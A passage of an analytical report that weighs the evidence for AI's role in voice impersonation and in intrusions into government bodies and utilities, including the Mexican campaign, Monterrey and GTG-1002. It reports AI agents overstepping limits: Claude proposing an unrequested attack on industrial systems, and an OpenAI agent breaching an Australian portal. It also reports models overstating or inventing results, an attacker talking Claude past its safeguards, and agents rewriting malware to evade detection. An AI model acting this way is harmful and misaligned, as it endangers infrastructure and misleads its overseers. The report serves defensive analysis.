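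The attempt seems to have failed. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, quotes an unnamed official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Goldman (2025) reported no public evidence that they had fooled any recipients. According to the cable, the campaign posed no direct cyber threat to the department, but information could be exposed if people outside the department were compromised. The cable attributed the impersonation to AI, but neither Lee nor CBS News reports any technical evidence for this.

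Lee also describes an earlier case in which someone contacted prominent people while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some of them heard a voice like hers that AI may have produced. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. If so, the impostor had this information before making the calls and did not use the voice to get it.

The evidence of AI use is much stronger for the calls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. Barrington and colleagues write that the maker of the recording used a commercial cloning service and received $150. The political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million. But the calls told voters to stay at home and weren't an attempt to get into any system.

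### Cases from 2026

In October 2026, Mexican authorities announced that they had arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) reports the allegation that the group used AI to pose on the phone as Supreme Court justices, governors and presidential staff, and had obtained large sums since at least 2021. A judge has ordered the five to face extortion charges. (Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) describes the officials as the people extorted, but the Mexican accounts say the group impersonated them.)

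Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reports that investigators believe the group used at least 19 phones. They matched some of the phones and SIM cards to numbers connected with victims, which links the group to the calls but doesn't establish that AI produced the voices. The group allegedly wanted money, jobs and contracts, and neither Mexican account reports that it gained access to a government computer. One alleged target was a company that develops technology for high-security identity documents, so this kind of fraud can come close to sensitive systems.

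It is hard to tell how much AI helped the scheme. The former treasurer allegedly used contacts from his government career to get phone numbers and learn about his targets. If the scheme began in 2021, it probably ran for some time without the cheap, convincing voice clones available now.

Other reports from late 2026 describe similar frauds. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) covers the imitation of one sheriff. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning before the US midterm elections about scams that included fake voter registration pages. Outside government, *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (WBAP, 2026) reports charges against three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives. These cases show that criminals expect to make money from cloned voices,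 but they are not evidence of intrusions into critical systems. Criminals may use the same skills against a help desk.

Investigators can establish that a caller used AI by finding the software, the voice-cloning account or the person who made the recording. A victim's impression is much weaker evidence. Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues mistook about a third of real recordings for AI, so some victims will probably blame AI for calls made by a human mimic.

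### Transcription and translation

Transcription could help an attacker by turning stolen recordings into searchable text. If an intruder stole 2,000 hours of recorded calls from a utility's control room, one person listening for eight hours a day would need 250 days to get through them. With transcripts, that person could search for promising passages and check only those. Transcription software existed before today's language models, so only the improvement over the older software counts as uplift. Much of that improvement may come from newer models' ability to pick out useful passages from the text.

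There is little public evidence that attackers use AI to transcribe or translate stolen recordings. Neither the two FBI warnings nor the accounts of the Rubio and Mexican cases mention it. That is only weak evidence that attackers aren't doing it, because a thief can sort recordings on their own computer, out of the victim's sight. A company that sells transcription might notice a customer doing this, but not if the thief runs an open-weight model instead.

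The evidence is better on how mishearing limits voice agents. For many of the scams that Fang and colleagues tested, most failures came from transcription errors, such as getting a username or password wrong. Even software that gets each character right 95% of the time will get a whole ten-character password right only about 60% of the time. Someone sorting stolen recordings can replay an unclear passage, but an agent on a live call has to ask the victim to repeat it, which may arouse suspicion.

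Background noise still disrupted voice agents in September 2026. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, nine of the systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with a television on in the background, because agents answered the broadcast or mistook it for the caller. Some of these failures came from the testers' setup, with noise reduction turned off in at least two cases. A control room with alarms and several people talking might cause similar trouble, though the test didn't include one.

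Translation could help attackers most in countries whose languages few foreign criminals speak. Utilities there may have had some protection because callers with poor grammar sound suspicious. The experiments by Fang and colleagues and by Figueiredo and colleagues did not test callers who used translation, so they can't show how much of that protection remains.

### Developers' limits on imitation

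OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech as well as its text before releasing the model in 2024. Its safety report described rare cases in which the model began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices recorded with actors and added a filter that ends the conversation if the model uses a different voice. In the company's internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful departure from the preset voices.

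This makes GPT-4o's voice mode a poor tool for imitating an official, but it doesn't affect companies that sell voice cloning. Barrington and colleagues used the same service for their experiment as was used for the Biden calls, and they note that it offered cloning for as little as $5 a month.

Limiting voice imitation also doesn't stop callers who don't need to sound like a particular person. Figueiredo and colleagues used ready-made voices and still got sensitive information from half of their participants. The language model in their system at first refused to help deceive people, but the researchers got around the refusal, as Fang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Both experiments date from 2024, so they don't show how often current voice products would refuse.

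## Intrusions into government bodies and utilities with AI help

Investigated intrusions are evidence of how attackers have used AI outside trials and simulated networks, where researchers choose the conditions. Companies that investigated intrusions in 2025 and 2026 reported that attackers using AI stole data from ministries, a tax authority and a water utility. None of these cases is good evidence that AI helped anyone take control of industrial equipment.

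### What investigators can see

An AI company can read its own account logs, which record what a user asked for, what the model answered and often which commands it ran. Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But such evidence covers only the people the company caught, and it leaves out whatever they did with another company's model or an open-weight one. The logs also may not show whether a password that the model reported stealing worked.

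Files left on an attacker's server can document a whole operation, including every AI model used. Researchers usually find these files because the attacker forgot to protect the server, so the researchers learn mostly about careless attackers. The files may also include a model's exaggerated reports of what it achieved.

Victims' records are the best evidence of what an intruder reached and took, unless the intruder deleted them. They are poor evidence of AI use, because a command looks about the same whether a person or a model issued it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that all the operations it covers were discovered through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, not through the victims' own defences. A careful attacker running an open-weight model on their own hardware might leave no sign of AI. The known cases are therefore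 a minimum, and they probably make attackers who use AI look more careless than they are.

### The Mexican campaign

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the campaign while looking for signs of attacks in progress. It recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, including long conversations with Claude.

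According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit named the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry, Monterrey's water utility, and the governments of four states (Mexico, Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas). The security company SOCRadar also lists Mexico City's health department, where the attacker exploited an email server. Gambit counts nine agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility.

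Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's technical report, which lists 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records, several million property records, and records of births, deaths and marriages. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include companies, dead people or duplicates. SOCRadar says the exposed data also included sensitive details about victims of domestic violence.

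Some of the alleged victims dispute this. The electoral institute told reporters it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to the security news site SC Media. These denials don't rule out a breach, since an organisation may not have noticed one. But Gambit's evidence comes from the attacker's side, and the alleged victims have not published records that would settle the matter. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding the day it published its findings.

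Claude helped the attacker find weaknesses, wrote the programs that exploited them, mapped the networks and ran commands inside them. A separate program of more than 17,000 lines passed data from 305 internal servers to GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports. The attacker used those reports to give Claude its next tasks.

Check Point Research reports that the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and AI ran 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity. These figures describe how the attacker and the model divided the work, but they don't measure uplift. An ordinary scanning program also carries out thousands of actions on one instruction, and nobody has compared this attacker with a similar one working without AI.

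The reports are better evidence of a real gain. If each one took a person an hour to write (a figure assumed for illustration), all 2,597 would take about 65 working weeks, but the campaign lasted less than eight weeks. Older software could have searched the same data for names and passwords, but it could not have explained which server to try next. The attacker had no guarantee that the explanations were right.

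The attacker claimed to be looking for flaws under a programme that rewards people for reporting them, but Claude objected that a legitimate tester would not need to hide their actions. Gambit found that the attacker took about 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards, although Claude continued to refuse occasional requests throughout the campaign. Anthropic confirmed the bypass and said it had banned the accounts.

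OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI was referring to other requests. A request to summarise documents looks harmless when nothing indicates that they are stolen.

### The Monterrey water utility

Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to examine the break-in at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts found in more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

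The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to map it. Claude found a server with software that connects industrial equipment to office systems and lets staff monitor and control it. Nobody had asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT). It identified what the software was for, rated it a valuable target because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended trying to get in.

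The login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that every attempt failed and that the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or gained any view of the utility's industrial operations. According to SOCRadar, the utility lost about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids.

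Dragos judged that the attacker's tools weren't novel or especially sophisticated, since they relied on publicly documented techniques, but the speed at which Claude built and improved them impressed its analysts. The main program for working inside the network had 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it as parts of it failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of development to hours. Nobody timed a programmer building the same tools without AI, so this estimate rests on the judgement of analysts who regularly examine attackers' software.

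It is harder to judge how much the unprompted discovery helped the attacker. A lack of knowledge about the plant limited sabotage in the invented water-plant example, and Claude didn't supply that knowledge here. It told the attacker that a route to the plant might exist, which an industrial engineer would have known from the product's name and anyone else could have learned from a search engine. But this attacker had shown no interest in OT and little knowledge of it, so they might never have searched. Many criminals break into utilities' office networks for data or money. If their AI tools now point out the industrial systems too, more of them may try to get into those systems.

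A step as small as setting a new password can decide whether an attack succeeds. Claude tried default passwords in Monterrey and they didn't work, probably because the utility had set its own. The owners of the controllers that CyberAv3ngers took over in 2023 had not set their own.

Dragos uses the Monterrey case to argue that preventive measures alone are becoming insufficient and that operators also need to monitor their industrial networks, a service it sells. In this case, a preventive measure seems to have been enough. But Dragos also makes two claims that play down the threat, which doesn't help its sales. It says it hasn't observed autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real attacks, and that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The second claim is more debatable after the 2026 laboratory results, in which agents manipulated real controllers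 without being told how the controllers worked.

### A Chinese espionage campaign and its critics

The Mexican attacker worked in a way that Anthropic had described in November 2025, about a month before the Mexican campaign began. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a group the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping its activity and banning its accounts.

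The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Its operators chose the targets. A program they had built then divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators claimed to work for security companies doing defensive tests. They approved the main transitions, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in, and decided which data to keep.

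Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It says the AI gained access to high-value targets, including major technology companies and government agencies, but doesn't name them.

The most quoted figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic bases it on the number and pace of requests, which at times reached several per second, too fast for a person typing. The figure depends heavily on what one counts. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The human share of that example is about 3% to 4% of the time, but it might be much larger if measured by importance, because the human chose the victim and decided whether to attack.

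Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This checking limits how much time such a system saves, though an agent that can try a password and see the result could do much of the password testing itself. Investigators also can't treat a model's own account of an intrusion as proof that it happened.

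Outside researchers disputed the report soon after it appeared. According to Check Point Research, this was because Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses or files other defenders would need to look for it in their own networks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* covers how autonomous the operation was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that Anthropic had played down the human contribution and was advertising its product's abilities.

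The complaint about missing traces is a good one, because only Anthropic saw the logs, and it admits that it could see only the use of Claude. The suspicion about marketing is weaker, because the company also published embarrassing facts, including that its safeguards had failed and that its model had invented results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) partly answers the critics. It includes technical traces for several newer cases and reports that the method used by GTG-1002 has spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. The Mexican campaign provides more independent evidence, since researchers recovered the attacker's own files and found a similar arrangement. That evidence makes Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 more believable, but it can't confirm the 80% to 90% figure or the number of victims.

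### Vietnam, Ukraine and Poland

Anthropic had described less automated attacks in August 2025. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* summarises five main cases, with targets in the United States, Vietnam and elsewhere. In one, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, hospitals and emergency services, and then demanded money to keep it private. In its later account of GTG-1002, Anthropic notes that people still closely directed the extortion operation, which began with already compromised remote-access connections. AI therefore helped more with speeding up the theft than with gaining access.

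In another case, a group linked to China used Claude for about nine months against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Anthropic thought the group had probably broken into telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. The evidence is again an AI company's view of its own accounts, which the victims have not publicly confirmed. Spies target telecommunications companies for the calls and messages they carry, and nothing in the case suggests that the group tried to interrupt a service.

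In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported malware that used an AI model while it ran. Someone had emailed the malware to government officials. It sent requests to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, hosted online by Hugging Face, and the model wrote the commands for gathering information and documents. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence.

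The evidence that the software used AI is very strong, because CERT-UA had the software itself. There is only weak evidence that AI made the attackers more capable, since the programmers could have written those few commands in advance, as their predecessors had for decades. Generating the commands each time might help the software avoid detection, but it also makes the software depend on an outside service that can cut it off. The attackers may have been experimenting.

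Of the three cases, the Polish one was the most serious attack on infrastructure but has the least evidence that AI played a role. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. They damaged equipment and cut communication with some of the farms, but electricity and heat supplies continued. CERT Polska, the national response team, suspected that a language model had written the central part of a data-destroying script. The attackers used that script at the manufacturing company, but they used different software to do the damage at the energy sites. CERT Polska's report therefore gives no good reason to think that AI made the attack on the energy system possible.

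### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most important case for governments is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a group known for spying on governments. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and makers of military drones.

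The operators used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a North African government's technology authority.

They also had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malicious software and, if so, rewrite it until it was no longer recognised. When defenders discover spies, the spies normally have to build new tools. Anthropic argues that automation shifts that burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory". Security products can also recognise software by its behaviour, which rewriting the code doesn't necessarily change.

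A second group, GTG-10007, worked from the Chinese city of Changsha and targeted about 50 organisations. It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates and argues more generally that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The students are imperfect evidence for that claim, because they were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

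Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could change the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If true, that would be the closest any of these cases comes to a physical effect, but Anthropic reports it only as the attackers' claim, and extortionists benefit from exaggerating.

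Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these groups used weaker ones. The company says AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the groups' work, but it has no similar groups working without AI to compare them with.

Attackers in another campaign targeted federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated their April intrusion at a transport organisation. The attackers repeatedly failed to extract a database of user accounts and revised their scripts after each failure. One of their servers hosted a program for chatting with several AI models. Unit 42 concluded that AI had written the scripts that eventually worked.

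That inference is reasonable, but people also revise scripts that fail, and a chat program on a server doesn't show what anyone asked it. This evidence is much weaker than the conversations Gambit collected. Eventus Security's *Operation Escaneo Targets Mexican Government and Financial Institutions* uses another name for the campaign and attributes it, with medium confidence, to a Mexican group. Unit 42 reports no access to the water utilities' control systems.

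In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website without an attacker directing it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal work at the company when it entered a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files. The prime minister said there was no evidence that it had accessed personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

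*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents penetrated security protections, which makes it less likely that the files were publicly accessible. OpenAI discovered the breaches, and the government learned of them almost three months after they happened. Australia's own monitoring apparently failed to detect an agent that was not trying to steal anything.

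### The cases compared

The ratings in this table are for the evidence that AI played the stated role, not for how serious the intrusion was.

| Target | AI's role | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government bodies, 2025–26 | Ran most remote commands, wrote tools, analysed stolen data | Large data theft, disputed by some victims | Strong: attacker's files, and bans by both AI companies |
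| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Found an industrial system unprompted and tried to enter it | Office data stolen, no control system reached | Strong: two companies examined the files |
| About 30 organisations, GTG-1002, 2025 | Did an estimated 80–90% of tactical work | A handful of intrusions | Moderate: one company's logs |
| At least 17 organisations, 2025 | Helped steal data and prepare extortion | Data theft | Moderate: one company's logs |
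| Vietnamese infrastructure, 2025 | Assisted at most stages | Probable intrusions | Moderate for AI use, weak for the result |
| Ukrainian officials, 2025 | Wrote commands for malicious software | Extent of theft unclear | Very strong: the software itself |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Possibly wrote a script used at a manufacturer | Equipment damaged, supply continued | Weak, and none for the energy sites |
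| Governments in Europe and elsewhere, GTG-20006, 2026 | Automated most stages, rewrote detected software | Email and identity records stolen | Moderate: one company's logs and technical traces |
| About 50 organisations, GTG-10007, 2026 | Searched for flaws and ran reconnaissance | Citizen records taken from one government agency | Moderate: one company's logs |
| Mexican ministries, transport and water bodies, 2026 | Probably wrote scripts to fix failures | Account database taken | Weak to moderate: inferred from scripts and a server |

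Anthropic supplied the main evidence for five of the ten rows, so the table shows more about how attackers use Claude than about how they use AI in general. Google's account of a criminal group's AI-built zero-day also relies on one company's evidence. Attackers who prefer open-weight models would be unlikely to appear in the table.

The attackers mostly stole data from office systems, which AI agents do well on simulated networks. One possible reason for the absence of sabotage is that spies and extortionists usually want information, and breaking a pump would attract attention without earning them anything. In Monterrey, though, the attacker tried to enter an industrial system after Claude suggested it, so a lack of interest can't explain every case.

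GTG-20006 may be the best case for measuring how much AI helps real attackers, because defenders were tracking Midnight Blizzard long before it had useful AI. They could compare how many organisations the group reached each month, and how quickly it replaced its tools once they were discovered, before and after it automated the work. The comparison would be rough, because the group's budget and priorities have also changed during the war in Ukraine.

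## Government warnings and the 2026 attacks on water systems

In late July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in several US states, and some communities lost water pressure or told residents to boil their water. Three weeks later, US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-written scripts (short programs) against industrial controllers. There is no public evidence that AI caused the water disruptions, though much of the coverage gave that impression by conflating the two events.

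### The April advisory and its July update

On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and other US agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They warned that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting these controllers since at least March. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The attackers altered the controllers' programs and the data on operators' screens, and some victims suffered interruptions and financial losses.

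The agencies thought the group had probably stepped up its attacks in response to the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. But the FBI traced the group's use of some internet addresses back to January 2025, so the group may have been preparing long before the war.

The attackers connected over the internet to badly configured controllers, using the programming software that the manufacturers supply to engineers. The agencies do not describe any sophisticated exploit.

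The original advisory concerned controllers made by Rockwell Automation. On 22 July the agencies added controllers made by Schneider Electric and Siemens. They also reported that, at one US victim, the attackers had loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies found other changes that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so that a process could become dangerous without the operators knowing.

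Removing a program's safety limits while leaving the rest working probably requires understanding at least part of it. The attackers had copied victims' control programs to their own servers, where they could study them, and an AI model might have helped. However, the agencies don't mention AI in their account of the group's methods.

### Pressure loss, flooding and boil-water notices

The attacks in Minnesota began four days after the update. The state's IT agency reported that attackers had targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to TechInformed's *Water cyberattacks span at least seven states, disrupt operations*. The town of Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly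 advised residents to boil their water.

On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that the attackers had reached Rockwell controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Operators could then no longer monitor the connected equipment, and in some cases they could not control it either. Sometimes the attackers first had to turn on the password function, which suggests that those controllers had no password.

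Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so officials may issue a boil-water notice before anyone has found contamination. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, notes that officials reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

The effects of the same intrusion varied widely between utilities. A utility that lost a controller used only for monitoring could operate much as before, and one that lost control of a pump could often run it by hand. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had to run equipment manually for an extended period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was largely unaffected because its control systems are not connected to the internet.

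CISA warned that even well-run utilities might unknowingly be exposed through unrecorded cellular modems that contractors had installed. This is a particular problem for small utilities with few technical staff, though free help had reached utilities in 26 states by November (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

### Why the counts differ

Reports of the attacks range from about 30 victims to more than 100, and from five affected states to 12. The figures differ mostly because people counted at different times and counted different things.

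The FBI and EPA counted states where utilities had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July. On 4 August, Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) gave a higher figure, which SecurityWeek's *Water Sector Cyberattacks Reportedly Hit at Least 12 States* attributes to ABC News. Two weeks later, the think tank CSIS published Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a tally based on press reports. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces its state-by-state figures. CISA then gave the first federal count of targets, in guidance that Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) dates to 21 August.

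| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | At least 7 states | FBI and EPA |
| 4 August | At least 12 states | ABC News |
| 18 August | 51 attacks in 5 states | Musheno |
| 21 August | More than 100 internet-exposed systems in July | CISA |

The increase from seven states to 12 probably reflects reports that arrived later. Musheno's tally covers fewer states because most of the 12 had not been publicly named. It lists 36 of the 51 attacks in Minnesota, which is consistent with the state's own count of "more than 30". It lists the rest in Michigan (nine), Georgia (three), New Jersey (two) and Alabama (one).

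CISA's figure is the easiest to misread. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA as referring to "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, but SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports this as a count of utilities. Americans often call a whole utility a "water system", but CISA's phrase could also mean single exposed installations, and one utility may have several. The figure covers all of July, including the weeks before the Minnesota attacks, and CISA says only that attackers targeted these systems, so some may have suffered no disruption.

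The United States has more than 150,000 water systems. Even if the 100 targets were all separate utilities, they made up only about one in 1,500 systems.

### Who attacked the water systems

Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert of the same day named a culprit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, US intelligence agencies were confident by 10 August that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was responsible but had made no formal attribution. They were still debating which group within the Guard had carried out the attacks. One of the newspaper's sources suggested that officials might be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had said he didn't think Iran was responsible.

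CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 attacks on Unitronics controllers, claimed responsibility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* says Iran was probably responsible but notes that Iranian groups publicise attacks to increase their impact, even when the claimed effects are false or exaggerated. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* quotes a post in which Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, wrote that it's "probably Iran" but that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics". Lee warned that another country could have made the attacks look Iranian.

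### The August warning about AI

The warning about AI came on 19 August, when the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The attackers, whom the agencies did not identify, were looking for Siemens controllers that were exposed to the internet or otherwise poorly protected. They used AI to turn public information about the controllers' known weaknesses into scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The six sectors they targeted most were water, energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, critical manufacturing and commercial facilities.

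The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance and developing their capabilities to cause disruption later. They reported no shutdown, flood or other physical effect from this activity. But the attackers had gained access to some controllers and read and changed data on them, possibly as a test. Changing data on a working controller can disrupt the process it controls, even if the attacker is only practising.

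The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts for attacking industrial systems, but they gave no figures for how long the work takes with and without AI. The scripts relied on free software that could already communicate with the controllers. A competent programmer could have used the same software without AI, so the gain was probably greatest for attackers who could not program well.

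The agencies also did not explain how they knew AI had written the scripts. They may have seen the attackers' conversations with a model, which is how researchers established AI's role in the break-in at Monterrey's water utility. An AI company may have told them about suspicious accounts. The NSA could have intelligence it can't publish. Or the agencies may have judged by the style of the code, which would be much weaker evidence, since people also write tidy, heavily commented code. The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* reports that several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, neither of which had replied by publication.

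The agencies used "likely" when describing the attackers' purpose but stated the use of AI as a fact. This is a small sign that they were confident about the AI use, though outsiders can't check whether they were right to be.

### Whether AI caused the water disruptions

TechRadar ran *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* under a headline saying that hackers were using the malware "to hit US critical infrastructure" at an unprecedented scale. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also describes the scripts as a means of compromising systems and omits the agencies' judgement that the attackers were mainly preparing. Sabin (2026) comes closer to linking the scripts with the water attacks in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, writing that hackers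 aimed an AI-generated script at a device that had played a key role in those attacks.

That is true of PLCs in general but not of the specific controllers involved. When the FBI described the July attacks, it had seen them only on Rockwell equipment. The August warning concerned Siemens equipment. The two companies' controllers generally use different protocols, so a script written for one would not normally work on the other.

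There are still reasons to suspect a connection. The agencies didn't say when the Siemens activity began, so it may have overlapped with the water attacks. The Iranian-linked group in the July update had targeted both makes of controller. According to Fixed Intel, OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to plan attacks on industrial systems. The attackers may well have asked a chatbot for help before July.

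The attackers in 2026 changed the settings of water-system controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which apparently had no password. They didn't need AI to do this. CyberAv3ngers had used much the same method in 2023, before AI agents could have done the work.

Attacking this many victims doesn't require AI either. If locking a utility out of a controller by hand took 20 minutes (an invented figure), one person could do it to 36 controllers in 12 hours, and the Minnesota attacks took place over two days. Finding the controllers would take longer, but internet-scanning services already did much of that work. The FBI and EPA suggest that the attackers might also have succeeded so often because outside contractors had supplied several victims with similar network arrangements. A method that worked on one victim could therefore work on the others.

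AI could have saved the attackers some time or let them reach a few more utilities. To show that it did, investigators would need evidence such as the attackers' scripts or account records from July, and none is public.

### The shutdown of a British power plant

On 22 August, the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system, according to the Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). According to CPO Magazine, a government spokesperson called the generator "tiny" compared with what would normally count as a power plant.

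The government's statement does not confirm that the shutdown lasted four days or that Iran was involved. SecurityWeek points out that almost everything publicly known comes from the Telegraph's report, which other newspapers largely relied on. The Irish Times reports that the NCSC had apparently received no outage reports from regulated power station operators. This doesn't contradict the Telegraph if the generator was too small to be regulated.

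The plant's four days offline are also weak evidence of how serious the intrusion was. The attackers may have damaged something, or the operator may have kept the plant off while engineers checked it. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. He had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

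Neither SecurityWeek nor the Irish Times reports any sign that AI played a part. The case matters mainly because someone might be able to repeat the attack. Britain has thousands of small generators, and losing many at once would be much worse than losing one.

### Attacks since September

i24NEWS's *US warns Iranian plots pose growing threat at home and abroad* (2026) reports that officials told Congress in November that attacks by Iranian-linked groups on US infrastructure had increased.

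On 30 November, Palo Alto Networks published findings on a new CyberAv3ngers campaign against industrial control systems in the American and British water and energy sectors. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that the group has moved from defacing the computers that operators use for monitoring to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. Palo Alto Networks calls this a significant escalation from the opportunistic attacks of 2023.

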